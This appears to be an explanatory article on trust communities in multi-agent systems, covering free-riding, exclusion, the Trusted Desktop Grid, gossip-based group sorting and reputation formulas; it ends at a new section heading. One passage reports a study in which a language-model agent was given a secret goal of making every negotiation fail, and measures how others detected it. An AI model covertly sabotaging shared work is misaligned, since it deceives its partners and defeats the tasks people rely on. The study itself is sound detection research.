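# Trust communities: how networks of autonomous agents detect and exclude free-riders and malicious members

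## What a trust community is and what it guards against

A trust community is a group of autonomous agents that rate one another's conduct, deal mainly with members who have behaved well, and refuse or expel those who take without giving or who do harm. In most of this research, an agent is a program that acts for a user and decides for itself whom to deal with and how, though in some experiments the agents are people. Researchers study such communities because many networks have no authority that can make members behave, so members have to protect themselves, mostly by choosing whom they deal with.

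### Open systems, trust and reputation

Trust communities operate in open systems, networks that agents may join and leave at will and whose members' inner workings nobody can inspect. *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems* (2024) gives the usual definition of an open system, one that agents continuously enter and leave, and extends it to tasks and resources that also come, go and change. Kantert's doctoral dissertation from Hannover, *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems* (2018), explains why openness makes cheating hard to control. The machines belong to different owners, so nobody can dictate how they behave, and nobody can punish the owner of a machine that cheats. An agent can join, exploit the others until they notice, and leave before it is penalised. In some networks it can return under a new name and collect whatever advantages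 newcomers get. Kantert therefore assumes no good will from agents. They may be broken or malicious, and one with a perfect record may start to cheat once it would benefit from doing so.

Agents remember their past dealings, and after each one the two partners rate each other. An agent uses its own ratings to form a trust value, its private estimate of how a particular partner will behave next time. An agent's reputation is a score that combines the ratings many others have given it. Reputation matters most at first meetings, when an agent that receives a request from a stranger asks the peers it trusts about their experience with that stranger.

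*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, distinguishes reputation, a public history that others can verify, from trust, a private standard that depends on the task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of what a partner requires for a high-stakes job.

A sanction is a disadvantage that follows from bad conduct. The everyday sanction in these systems is a bad rating, which makes it harder for an agent to get others to work for it; a good rating is the corresponding reward. Exclusion is a harsher sanction, in which the others refuse all dealings with an agent or, if the community has a membership list, remove it from the list. *Trusted Community* (Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues, 2013) describes expulsion as the ultimate punishment. It is hard to think of a harsher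 one in an open system, because the community has no control over the agent's machine or its owner.

### Why free-riding pays, and what exclusion changes

A free-rider uses what others provide and gives too little or nothing in return. A small example of what experimental economists call a public goods game shows the temptation to free-ride. Four agents hold 10 units each. Whatever they put into a common pool doubles, and all four then receive an equal share of the pool, including any who put in nothing.

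If all four contribute, the pool grows from 40 to 80 and each ends with 20. If one holds back, the pool grows from 30 to 60 and each agent receives 15. The three contributors end with 15, while the free-rider ends with 25 because it also kept its original 10. Each unit an agent contributes becomes two, but the agent gets back only a quarter of that, or half a unit, so it does better by holding back whatever the others do. With two free-riders, the contributors end with 10, no better off than without the pool. With three, the remaining contributor ends with 5. If nobody contributes, all four keep the 10 they started with.

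If the contributors exclude the lone free-rider, the three of them divide 60 and get 20 each again, while the outsider keeps its 10. Free-riding now yields less than contributing, so the temptation is gone. The contributors also gain, from 15 to 20 each. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) contrasts exclusion with the punishment in most earlier models, where the punisher gives up some of its own payoff to penalize the free-rider. IIASA (2012), the Austrian institute where Sasaki worked, compared the shared payoff to a pie that gives each person more when fewer people share it.

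The pie comparison fits only benefits that people use up as they share them. Barring someone from a lit street, if that were possible, would not give the others more light. The gain from exclusion must also exceed the resources it takes, and in the example that gain is 5 units for each contributor.

Exclusion also deters free-riding better the sooner the others detect it. The free-rider gains 5 more than it would by being honest in each round it goes undetected, and loses 10 in each round it spends outside the group. If the others notice after one round, a single round of exclusion more than cancels the gain. If they need four rounds, the gain is 20, and they must exclude the free-rider for more than two rounds before it is worse off for having cheated. Exclusion deters agents that expect to need the community later, but an agent that leaves after its first success or returns under a new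 name avoids this loss.

### The Trusted Desktop Grid

In the pool example, everyone can see who contributed, and the contributors act together. Agents in the Trusted Desktop Grid, a computing network that researchers studied in simulation during the 2010s, compute pieces of work for one another without either advantage. In *Enduring Institutions and Self-Organising Trust-Adaptive Systems for an Open Grid Computing Infrastructure*, Bernard, Klejnowski and colleagues present the grid as a way to avoid free-riding through its agents' local trust decisions, with no central server to police them.

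*Decentralised Trust-Management Inspired By Ant Pheromones* (Edenhofer, Tomforde and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents share work. A user gives an agent a job made up of independent work units. In one of Kantert's examples, the job is an animated film and the units are its frames. The agent, as submitter, lists the workers it trusts, asks them to take units, and computes any that nobody takes. Every agent is also a worker. When it receives a request, it compares the rewards it expects from accepting and from refusing. If it accepts, it adds the unit to its queue. After it returns the result, the submitter checks the result and the two agents rate each other. In the paper's simulations, 100 agents traded jobs of 7 to 15 units over 300,000 time steps, and each unit took 750 to 1,000 steps to compute.

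Some results take much less work to verify than to compute. To check others, the submitter has to give the same work unit to several workers and accept the result only if their answers match, which multiplies the load on the whole network. Agents that trust one another can skip this duplication, which is one of the main benefits of belonging to a trust community.

*Formal Specification and Analysis of Trusted Communities* (Steghöfer, Nafz and colleagues, 2010) reduces an agent's role to three decisions: which peer to offer a work unit to, whether to accept a unit from another agent, and whether another agent's refusal was justified. The third is the difficult one, because a worker with a full queue helps the submitter by refusing.

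The benefit of taking part is time, and the researchers measure it as speedup:

speedup = time the agent would need to do the work alone ÷ time it takes with others' help

In Kantert's version, the submitter hands out all the units at once, so the total time with help is that of the slowest worker, including communication. For example, an agent working alone needs 10,000 steps for a job of ten units that take 1,000 steps each. With ten workers that each spend 1,000 steps computing and 250 communicating, it has all the results after 1,250 steps, a speedup of 8. If one worker returns its unit only at step 5,000, the speedup drops to 2.

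An agent that finds no partners does all its own work and has a speedup of 1. When the speedup is below 1, waiting and repeated work take more time than the help saves. Suppose several workers return useless results and the agent, after redoing those units, finishes at step 12,500. Its speedup is 0.8, so it would have finished sooner alone. Kantert and Edenhofer and colleagues both treat agents as self-interested, so an agent in this position leaves, and those who stay have one fewer worker.

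Speedup doesn't account for the machine time an agent spends working for others. Klejnowski and colleagues count that time against an agent in their measure of its utility, since a user would like fast results without lending the machine to anyone. Free-riding is appealing in the grid because a free-rider can get the same speedup as an honest agent without giving up any machine time, as long as the others serve it.

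### Types of behaviour

The simulations use a few stereotyped types of agent. The table lists the types in Kantert's dissertation and the sloppy agent that Edenhofer and colleagues add.

| Type | What it does when others ask it to work | Effect on honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Works for agents with good reputations; may refuse when its queue is full | Helps them; this is the honest type |
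| Free-riding | Refuses every request, yet submits its own work | Takes up their machine time |
| Egoist | Accepts, then returns false results | Wastes their time; causes errors if nobody checks |
| Strategic | Behaves well at first, later acts like a free-rider or an egoist, and may switch back | Does the same harm, but is harder to detect |
| Altruistic | Accepts every request, whoever sends it | Helps them, but helps offenders too |
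| Sloppy | Accepts only a certain share of the units on offer | Gives less help than it could |

The name "egoist" is slightly misleading, because the adaptive agents are also self-interested and cooperate because they benefit. In the grid, an egoist is a malicious agent, meaning one that harms others for gain or as an end in itself. It can do more damage than a free-rider, because a refusal reaches the submitter early enough to ask someone else, while a false result arrives only after the unit has waited in a queue. Egoists are also less conspicuous than the table suggests. In the simulations of Edenhofer and colleagues, they falsified a result with a probability of 0.2, so about four in five of their results were sound and earned them good ratings.

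The meaning of "egoist" varies between papers. In Steghöfer and colleagues' formal specification, an egoist accepts work units but fails to deliver some of them. They use it to model both malicious users and innocent ones who suddenly need their machines, and the submitter sees the same missing result in either case.

Experimenters programmed the behaviour of all these agent types. When honest agents in a simulation isolate free-riders and egoists, that is good evidence that the mechanism can handle those behaviours, but much weaker evidence that it can handle an opponent who studies it and looks for a gap. The strategic agent, which Kantert calls "cunning", is a first step towards such an opponent. According to Kantert, a community without formal membership detects and isolates this agent only temporarily.

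Altruists cause a different problem because they can weaken a community's sanctions against free-riders. Normally, submitters stop offering a free-rider work and workers stop accepting work from it. Steghöfer and colleagues concentrate on the submitters. A free-rider gets a bad rating for each unjustified refusal and never a good one, so its standing can only fall, and submitters eventually choose other agents if any are available. But losing these offers doesn't hurt a free-rider, since it was refusing the work anyway. It is hurt when workers refuse its jobs, and this requires nearly all of them to refuse, including the altruists.

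An altruistic agent in Kantert's sense breaks the unanimity because it works even for agents it knows to be attackers. If a free-rider submits the ten-unit job from the earlier example and only five altruists accept it, taking two units each, the job finishes after 2,000 steps of computing and 250 of communication. That is a speedup of about 4.4, so the free-rider has no reason to leave or reform. The altruists' machines are also busy when honest agents need them. Kantert says altruists generally raise the grid's performance but may be counted among the badly behaved agents in this respect. The harm comes from serving without conditions, which the "altruistic" agent of Steghöfer and colleagues does not do. It accepts all work from submitters in acceptable standing and refuses the rest, so free-riders can still be excluded.

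### Where the idea came from, and the stages of the task

The technical idea of a trust community grew out of Organic Computing, a field that studies systems of many adaptable parts that organise themselves. From about 2010, groups at the universities of Hannover and Augsburg studied trust in such systems through OC-Trust, a joint research unit supported by the German Research Foundation. In *Trustworthy Organic Computing Systems*, Steghöfer, Kiefhaber and colleagues (2010) defined trust broadly enough to include safety, security and ease of use. They placed the search for selfish and malicious agents under "credibility", the belief that a partner is able and willing to take part as one would wish. They also sketched an early version of "Trusted Communities", whose agents would become more selfish or more generous in response to social reward and punishment, and would not need to keep checking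 known partners. These early communities were implicit, defined by which agents dealt with each other in practice. Klejnowski and colleagues later described an explicit kind, with members and an elected manager.

Agents built on language models now face a similar problem outside simulation. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a deployment in which such agents responded to two non-catastrophic warning incidents by beginning to keep a trust level for each contact in memory and to check outcomes instead of relying on claims. When one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs, the warning spread to the others. These few selected episodes show that agents can adopt the practice without a designer prescribing it, but not how often they do or how well it protects anyone.

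To run a trust community, agents have to find one another and decide whom to admit. They record conduct and turn the records into reputations, which they use to try to tell free-riders and malicious agents from honest ones. They then choose a sanction. If they choose exclusion, carrying it out depends on whether members are willing to take part. They also need rules for newcomers, for offenders who return under new names and for those who may deserve a second chance, as well as defences against false ratings from colluding groups or from one party with many identities. Finally, they need a way to recover from a trust breakdown, in which bad ratings have spread so far that honest agents refuse to deal with one another.

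## Forming the community and admitting members

A trust community can form as a by-product of ratings, or agents can found one deliberately and appoint a manager. A third design sorts a whole population into better and worse groups, so every agent belongs to a group, including free-riders.

### Implicit communities

In an implicit community, no agent keeps a list of members or explicitly represents the community. Two agents that serve each other well raise each other's ratings, so each becomes more likely to send the other work and to accept work from it. Fewer and fewer agents accept work from badly rated agents, which end up at the edge of the network, computing most of their jobs themselves. Admission is also informal, since an agent becomes a member once enough others exchange work with it.

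Whether this keeps free-riders out depends on the three decisions that Steghöfer and colleagues isolated: choosing a worker, accepting a request and judging a refusal. Their 2010 analysis left the exact rules open and asked what those rules must satisfy. It gives each agent a score built from the experiences that all submitters have had with it:

score = α × good experiences − (1 − α) × bad experiences

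A weight α below one half makes a bad experience count for more than a good one. Workers refuse any submitter with a negative score, so they still serve strangers, who start at zero.

Steghöfer and colleagues sketched a proof that a free-rider's score never rises and keeps falling. The proof covers everything that can happen after a submitter sends the free-rider a work unit. The free-rider either refuses or does nothing until the submitter's timer runs out, and in both cases the submitter records a bad experience. The submitter never records a good one, because a free-rider never returns a result. An induction extends the argument to runs of any length.

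The proof assumes that new work keeps arriving, that submitters sometimes choose the free-rider, and that they judge its refusals unjustified. If submitters stop choosing the free-rider, which is the goal, the second assumption no longer holds, but this matters little because the free-rider's score stays low. But a low score leads to exclusion only if submitters prefer workers with higher scores and can find enough of them.

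The assumption about refusals matters most. A worker with a full queue sends the same refusal as a free-rider, and Steghöfer and colleagues left the rule for telling the two apart to later work.

The case analysis also exposed a flaw in the specification that simulations can easily miss. If a free-rider refused a request after it had timed out, the submitter would record two bad experiences for one work unit. An honest worker that was slow to refuse would receive the same double penalty. The remedy is to treat any refusal after a timeout as justified.

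The result covers only free-riders. An egoist delivers some sound results, so its score can rise. If it fails on a share *p* of the units it accepts, and submitters notice every failure, its score changes on average by α(1 − p) − (1 − α)p = α − p per unit, so it falls in the long run only if p exceeds α. For example, the score of an agent that spoils one result in five would rise under any α above 0.2. To exclude that agent, submitters would have to count a bad experience more than four times as heavily as a good one, which would also exclude honest agents with unreliable machines.

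### The life cycle of an explicit community

Agents in an implicit community face a good deal of uncertainty. Reif, Anders and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy Open Self-Organising Systems* (2016) that these agents still have to duplicate work to protect themselves. An explicit community is meant to remove that need by creating a partly closed system inside the open one. It has at least two members, including the manager, and an agent can belong to only one community at a time.

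Before any organisation exists, agents take precautions with everyone and rate every exchange, and some of them come to trust one another. Klejnowski and colleagues wanted communities to form only where members would gain, so mutual trust alone does not trigger one. Each agent also compares its present utility with the utility it predicts for itself as a member. Utility rises with the agent's reward, which depends mainly on how quickly valid results come back, and falls with the effort of exchanging messages and working for others. An agent has reason to expect an improvement if it does a lot of work for others relative to the work it submits, or if it has to ask many agents before one accepts.

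Once enough agents want to start a community, they enter the formation phase. They negotiate over whom else to include, since they have not all dealt with the same partners, and then elect a manager. According to Reif and colleagues, the election uses standard algorithms that networked computers use to agree on a leader, and it can take account of trust, reputation and availability.

In the maintenance phase that follows, members periodically repeat the comparison, now with actual figures from their membership, and leave if membership has not made them better off. If too many leave, the manager dissolves the community. Everyone is then unattached again, and another community may form later.

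Admission stays open during maintenance. For example, an agent that arrived late could not have joined at the start because it had no trust relations with the founders. It can keep trading with members and outsiders, and it joins once it expects to gain and the community finds it acceptable. The manager also searches for candidates and observes them before deciding whether they would improve the group.

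In *Using Trusted Communities to Improve the Speedup of Agents* (Klejnowski, Niemann and colleagues, 2014), a new member enters a contract with the manager and all other members, promising to process completely any work unit a fellow member gives it. This largely removes the problem of judging refusals, because any refusal within the community breaches the contract. False results take longer to prove, but members can share the work of checking.

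### What members gain

Members gain most from skipping duplicate computation. If an outsider needs three matching copies of every result, a ten-unit job takes 30 units of computing, compared with ten inside the community. According to Reif and colleagues, BOINC, a widely used platform for volunteer computing, had an overhead of 50 per cent or more because it computed every work unit at least twice.

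Members can also share information they would hide from outsiders, such as how they choose workers. An outsider that knew an agent's exact criteria could make itself look unsuitable to avoid being asked to work. In a small trusted group, one agent can schedule everyone's jobs. This tends to be fairer and more predictable than having each agent find its own workers, but it would not scale to the whole open network. Members can also pool their ratings, which gives each member more information with fewer messages.

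### The manager, and why communities dissolve

The manager decides on admissions, issues norms (published rules of conduct), watches members and punishes misconduct, with expulsion as the last resort. It has to watch even members that earned admission, since a strategic agent may stop working once it gets in. Watching everyone all the time would take too many resources, so Reif and colleagues have the manager check only some members at a time. It picks members that have been accused or have a low reputation, or chooses them by rota or at random.

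The manager is also an ordinary member that joined for its own benefit. If it did all the management itself, its utility would drop and it would leave. It therefore delegates tasks such as scouting for new members, and it has to spread them fairly because an overburdened member will leave too. The manager needs compensation for the tasks it keeps. The most general arrangement that Klejnowski and colleagues propose is for other members to handle all its ordinary dealings in the grid on its behalf. If the manager leaves anyway, the members elect another.

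Each departure makes membership less attractive for those who stay, because they have fewer trusted partners and must divide the management tasks among fewer agents. Suppose running a community takes 60 units of effort per period, which the members share equally, and each member gains 1 unit from every fellow member. The following table shows what membership is then worth.

| Members | Gain for each | Cost for each | Net benefit |
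|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Once two members leave, the community is no longer worthwhile, and all eight who remain would do better to leave too, even though none of them has misbehaved. A community needs a critical number of founders for the same reason.

Klejnowski and colleagues expect the manager to lighten the load of a member that is about to leave. In the example, if the manager excuses one of the nine members from all management tasks, the other eight each carry a load of 7.5 and still gain 8. Their net benefit is 0.5, whereas it would be −0.5 if the ninth member left. Excusing two members would raise the load on the other seven to about 8.6 each, which is more than they gain, so the manager has to weigh each concession.

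The 2013 paper only described a planned evaluation. In 2014, Klejnowski and colleagues published a simulation of 100 agents, some adaptive, some free-riding and some selfish, with machines of different speeds. Each agent submitted about 21 jobs averaging 16 units. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times under each of three conditions, allowing no community, one community or any number of communities. Without a community, agents chose partners by reputation.

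Average speedup was higher with a community than without, and highest when several could form, but results varied widely between runs, both with and without communities. Reputation alone also isolated persistently uncooperative agents. The explicit community added faster service for its members, but these runs are not evidence that it catches offenders whom ratings would miss.

### Sorting agents by gossip

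Sharmila Savarimuthu and her colleagues at the University of Otago took a different approach to free-riding in file-sharing networks. They wanted to protect agents that share without expelling the others from the society. In the version that Savarimuthu, Purvis and colleagues (2013), in *Gossip-Based Self-Organising Agent Societies and the Impact of False Gossip*, describe, 100 agents start in five random groups. Sharing a file costs the giver 0.1 and brings the receiver 1. Each agent has a fixed cooperativeness from 0 (it never shares) to 10 (it always does). The algorithm works as follows:

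1. An agent asks a member of its own group for a file, then tells a randomly chosen third member whether it got one. Each agent stores the ten latest reports it has heard.
2. Before answering a request, an agent asks five random members what they have heard. If the reports make the requester the worst cooperator in the group, it refuses. Otherwise it shares or not, according to its own cooperativeness.
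3. An agent decides to leave its group after ten such refusals, or when others have failed to share with it more often than it tolerates. Tolerance varies from agent to agent.
4. The leaver collects its fellow members' memories of groups they used to belong to, takes the most recent figure for each group, and applies to the best one first. If it wanted better company and no better group accepts it, it stays where it is. If it is leaving because others refused it, it works its way down the list.
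5. A random member of the new group asks five members of the old group about the applicant, and admits it if its estimated cooperativeness reaches the new group's entry value.
6. A group that reaches 40 members splits into a more cooperative half and a less cooperative half. A group that falls below five dissolves, and its members apply elsewhere.

The entry value depends on the group's cooperativeness, C, and its size, S:

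entry value = C − 25 ÷ (10 − S)² + 10^(S − 25)

The program keeps the entry value between 0 and 10, and sets it low for any group of ten or fewer members. A group with a cooperativeness of 6 has an entry value of about 4.4 when it has 14 members, so it accepts agents somewhat worse than its average. At 25 members the value is about 6.9, so newcomers from other groups must be better than the group's average. At 26 members the value jumps to 10.

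No agent with a record can meet that last value, because *Socially-Inspired Mechanisms for Restricting Exploitation in Artificial Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, 2011) estimates cooperativeness as if the applicant were going to refuse the next request. Even an agent that has shared nine times out of nine gets only 9. Under that rule, a group can grow further only by admitting agents nobody has reports about, such as new arrivals.

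#### Results

Savarimuthu tested a slightly earlier version on a fixed population of 100 agents. Over 30 runs, the standard deviation of cooperativeness between the groups rose from an average of 0.71 at the start to 3.27 at the end. Agents needed to ask only a few others for gossip, as the final standard deviation was 2.80 when they consulted two, 3.22 with five and 3.23 with fifteen.

Agents never sorted themselves in variants where they moved to random groups or relied only on their own memories of groups they had left. Those memories went out of date as other agents came and went, so members have to pool what they know.

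In an earlier design, a monitor for each group picked new members from a pool. The groups separated when the monitors could see whether a candidate's last group had promoted it for cooperating or expelled it. They did not separate when the monitors picked the highest-scoring candidates, because those were usually agents that had exploited their partners.

*Gossip-Based Self-organising Open Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Purvis and colleagues, 2012) studies societies that agents can join and leave. New groups formed as the population grew to about 130. When it shrank to about 40, only a few groups remained, all with a cooperativeness of around 5, and good and bad agents were no longer separated until more agents arrived. Agents also sorted themselves better when they stayed longer, because they had more time to gather gossip and act on it.

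#### False gossip

In these experiments, Savarimuthu and colleagues assumed that nobody lies, reasoning that members of the same group have no motive to. They later dropped this assumption and made some agents report the opposite of what had happened. When 25 per cent of agents lied, the groups still separated, though less clearly. At 50 per cent, they did not separate at all. At 75 per cent, the result was similar to that at 25 per cent, and when every agent lied, the groups separated well again.

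A short calculation explains this pattern. If a share *q* of reports is false, an agent with cooperativeness *c* appears on average to have cooperativeness 5 + (1 − 2q)(c − 5). An agent that shares seven times out of ten looks like a 7 when nobody lies, a 6 when a quarter do, a 5 when half do and a 3 when everyone does. When half lie, all agents look like a 5, so the reports can't be used to sort them. When everyone lies, similar agents still look similar and still end up together, but the wrong agents get refused, because the member that appears to be the worst cooperator is really the best.

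The liars in these simulations reversed every report, whoever it concerned, but real liars would probably be more selective. The admission check looks especially vulnerable to selective lying because it relies on references from the applicant's old group, whose members have an incentive to praise a free-rider they want to be rid of. The simulated agents also never changed how cooperative they were, so the results don't cover a strategic agent that shares until it reaches the best group and then stops.

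### Choosing between the designs

An implicit community has no management to maintain, but its honest agents keep spending resources on duplicate work. Reif and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit community needs significantly more upkeep, but report that it had lower overhead and more reliable relations than other forms of organisation in their simulated grid. This suggests that the work saved can outweigh the upkeep. The saving should be greatest where results take a lot of work to check and agents stay long enough to make up for the effort of organising. An implicit community may be enough for brief dealings with results that anyone can verify.

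The explicit design also reacts faster when a trusted agent turns bad. Suppose a worker has a trust value of 0.9, each failure lowers that value by 0.1, and its partner deals only with agents above 0.3. The worker can fail six times before the partner drops it, whereas a manager can end its membership after one breach. However, an explicit community is slow to form because its members must first build mutual trust through ordinary dealings. Gossip sorting is also slow, taking hundreds or thousands of rounds in the simulations, and free-riders can still exploit others in their group. Gossip sorting makes most sense where the designers want to keep every agent in the society and one bad exchange does little harm.

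Researchers disagree most about whether to rely on a manager. Savarimuthu objects that central controllers become bottlenecks as a system grows and can bring it down if they fail. Klejnowski and colleagues argue that, where behaviour changes quickly, a single agent can destabilise a group that has no coordinated management. Their main example is the clan, an earlier design with trust but no manager. Any member of a clan can invite others, which Reif and colleagues consider a vulnerability to concerted attacks.

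Both objections seem sound. The 2013 design only partly addresses Savarimuthu's, because it provides for a new election when the manager leaves but provides no way to remove a manager that stays and abuses its position.

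## Recording behaviour and computing reputation

Agents need a record of each other's behaviour to admit, sort and expel one another sensibly. The formula that turns their ratings of one another into a reputation score affects which jobs honest agents will accept, how long an agent that starts misbehaving can benefit from its earlier good reputation, and whether a known offender scores differently from a stranger.

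### What agents rate

In the Trusted Desktop Grid, a worker receives a positive rating for finishing a work unit and a negative one for rejecting or cancelling it. Kantert uses a scale from −1 to 1, with zero as neutral, and norms set the size of each rating. One norm gives a worker a larger positive rating when the submitter has a low reputation, because newcomers need somebody to work for them.

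Other systems use coarser or finer scales. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003), the downloader of a file rates the provider +1 for a genuine, intact file and −1 for a fake or broken one. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) lets a rater report some satisfaction and some dissatisfaction with the same transaction. It also allows valuable transactions to count for more, so that an agent's rating doesn't depend on trivial ones.

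*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service through which AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Raters choose a score between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless) using written descriptions of each level. A rating counts half as much if the rater inspected something without using it.

It also matters what the ratings measure. Chard and colleagues took three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and had a language model judge them against written criteria. An agent's average mark had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.03). A second model largely agreed with the first (a correlation of 0.85), though two models can make the same mistakes. A community that counted upvotes would be measuring something other than the quality of its members' comments.

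### The plain average and the weighted score

Earlier versions of the grid scored each agent by the plain average of its ratings. Kantert points out that this gives a self-interested agent with a perfect score a reason to refuse useful but less urgent jobs, although the community wants somebody to do them. For example, if an agent with three ratings of 1 does three such jobs and earns 0.5 for each, its average falls from 1 to 0.75.

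Kantert's weighted score divides by the total size of the ratings, ignoring their signs, instead of by their number:

plain average = sum of ratings ÷ number of ratings

weighted score = sum of ratings ÷ sum of their absolute values

Ratings of 1, 1 and −0.5 add up to 1.5. The plain average is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5, and the weighted score, which divides by the sum of the ratings' absolute values, is 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6. If the agent earns a weak good rating of 0.2, the average drops to about 0.43 while the weighted score rises to about 0.63. An agent with only good ratings keeps a weighted score of 1 however small they are, so it has no reason to turn down minor jobs.

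One defect remains if agents store ratings in a queue of limited length, typically 500 to 1,000. Once the queue is full, each new rating pushes out the oldest. In a queue with room for only three ratings, a new 0.5 would push out the first 1 and leave 1, −0.5 and 0.5, and the weighted score would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 after a good deed. Kantert considers this a borderline case with little impact, but removes it with a method called exponential smoothing. The agent keeps just two running totals for each partner, P for good ratings and N for bad ones. When a rating *r* arrives, the agent multiplies both totals by a factor α, typically between 0.95 and 0.999, and adds (1 − α) × |r| to the total it belongs to. The score is then

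smoothed score = (P − N) ÷ (P + N)

This takes 8 bytes per partner, compared with 4,000 for a queue of 1,000 ratings.

Kantert compared the three scores in a simulated grid of 100 adaptive agents. Partway through, 100 egoists joined and spoiled or cancelled 80 per cent of the jobs they accepted. Over 50 runs, the honest agents' average reputation was 0.59 with the plain average, 0.98 with the weighted score and 0.99 with smoothing. The egoists ended near −0.75 under all three. Their speedup was still about 2 under the plain average, so they gained from staying, but it dropped to about 1 under the other two scores.

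The egoists' scores hardly differed, so the improvement must have come from how honest agents behaved or were treated. One plausible reason is the norm that gives stronger ratings for serving agents of low reputation. Under the plain average, a worker could protect its score by serving egoists for strong ratings and avoiding reputable submitters, who could give it only weak ones. Under the weighted score, an agent near the maximum gains little from this.

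### Beta reputation and the amount of evidence

The weighted score doesn't show how long a record is. An agent with a single rating of 0.1 scores 1, and so does an agent with 500 ratings of 1. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this by treating reputation as an estimate of a probability. They assume that an agent has some unknown probability of behaving well, and that before any dealings every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *r* good and *s* bad dealings, the rules of probability give a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value now is. Its mean is

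expected share of good dealings = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

An agent with no record scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. An agent with seven good dealings and one bad one scores 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, slightly below its actual share of good dealings, 0.875. The difference shrinks as the record grows.

Jøsang and Ismail also rescale this mean to run from −1 to 1, which gives (r − s) ÷ (r + s + 2). This is the weighted score with 2 added to the denominator, which keeps the scores of short records close to zero. The following table compares the scores, counting a rating of 0.5 as half a good dealing.

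| Ratings | Plain average | Weighted score | Beta, from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 100 ratings of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.69 |

The mean doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with one good and one bad dealing has an expected share of 0.5, as does an agent with 50 of each and an agent nobody has met. The curve narrows as evidence accumulates, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 after two evenly split dealings and 0.05 after a hundred. An agent choosing a partner for an important job can therefore require both a high score and a narrow curve.

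Cairn presents this second quantity as a confidence value, n ÷ (n + 3), where *n* is the amount of evidence. It then publishes a weighted average of the mean and the neutral value 0.5, using the confidence as the mean's weight. If an agent's first rating is the worst possible, the mean falls to one third, but confidence is only a quarter, so the published score is 0.458 and one hostile or mistaken rater can do little damage. Unrated agents have a score of 0.5 and zero confidence, and Cairn does not recommend agents with confidence below 0.3.

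When the agents are language models, they can count each other's good and bad acts and leave the beta formula to ordinary code. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran series of negotiations among five such agents, one of which had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each negotiation, the agents counted the good and bad acts they had observed in each of the others, such as a confirmed compromise or an unexplained change of position. Code then turned the counts into beta scores. In the main setting, with two different models, honest agents ranked the saboteur below everyone else in 89.5 to 95.4 per cent of assessments. When the models worked out the scores themselves, the results ranged from 74 to 98 per cent, depending on the model and on whether it followed a fixed list of criteria or chose its own. Code was the only method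 that did well with both models, though it was not the best for either.

The saboteur's score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to its starting value of 0.5, while honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The agents recorded a lot of good conduct but little bad conduct. They could identify the saboteur by comparing it with partners they knew well, but a rule such as "refuse anyone below 0.4" would have missed it.

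### Forgetting

The basic beta model treats an agent's probability of behaving well as fixed (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). Real agents change, so designers reduce the influence of old ratings, a practice called forgetting. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) distinguishes two common methods. A sliding window keeps only the latest ratings. Kantert's queue works this way, and so did eBay's system in 2003, which added up six months of ratings, according to Kamvar and colleagues. A forgetting factor keeps every rating but steadily reduces its weight.

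In the beta system, the scorer multiplies *r* and *s* by a factor λ between 0 and 1 before adding each new rating. Suppose an agent earns 25 good ratings and then only bad ones. Its expected share of good dealings falls below 0.5 at the 26th bad rating without forgetting, but at the seventh with λ = 0.9. An agent that starts with 250 good ratings would also fall below 0.5 at the seventh bad rating, instead of the 251st, so the longer record doesn't let it cheat more times before reaching that threshold.

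Faster forgetting leaves less evidence. With λ = 0.9, the remembered ratings never add up to more than 10, so even a flawless agent can't score above 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92. If only the latest rating counts, the maximum is two thirds. The score also becomes noisier, since a short run of bad luck affects it more.

Kantert's smoothing and the beta system's factor take effect only when a new rating arrives, so an inactive agent's score stays the same. Newer designs reduce the weight of evidence as time passes. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, shrinks both terms of the beta fraction in proportion, so an absent agent with seven good ratings and one bad keeps its score of 0.8, with less and less evidence behind it. Cairn halves the weight of the ratings every three days but leaves the neutral starting values unchanged, so an agent needs new good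 ratings to maintain a high score. Without them, the same agent's mean drops to 0.75 after three days and 0.69 after six, before any adjustment for confidence.

An offender's bad reputation fades in the same way. In Cairn's simulations, agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad soon lost most of their requests. Nobody was rating them any more, so their scores drifted back towards neutral. Other agents then tried them again, and their reputations soon fell again.

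These simulations also show that a reputation system depends on continued dealings with badly rated agents. Chard and colleagues measured how well reputation scores identified liars, on a scale where 1 means the system flagged every liar and nobody else. The system's accuracy was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with high reputation scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused every partner below a threshold, because nobody collected further evidence about the liars.

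For language-model agents, the age of evidence may be a poor guide to whether it is out of date, because a provider can replace the model behind a service overnight without changing the service's name. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that such a change immediately invalidate the earlier evidence and require a new check.

### EigenTrust: weighing raters by their own reputation

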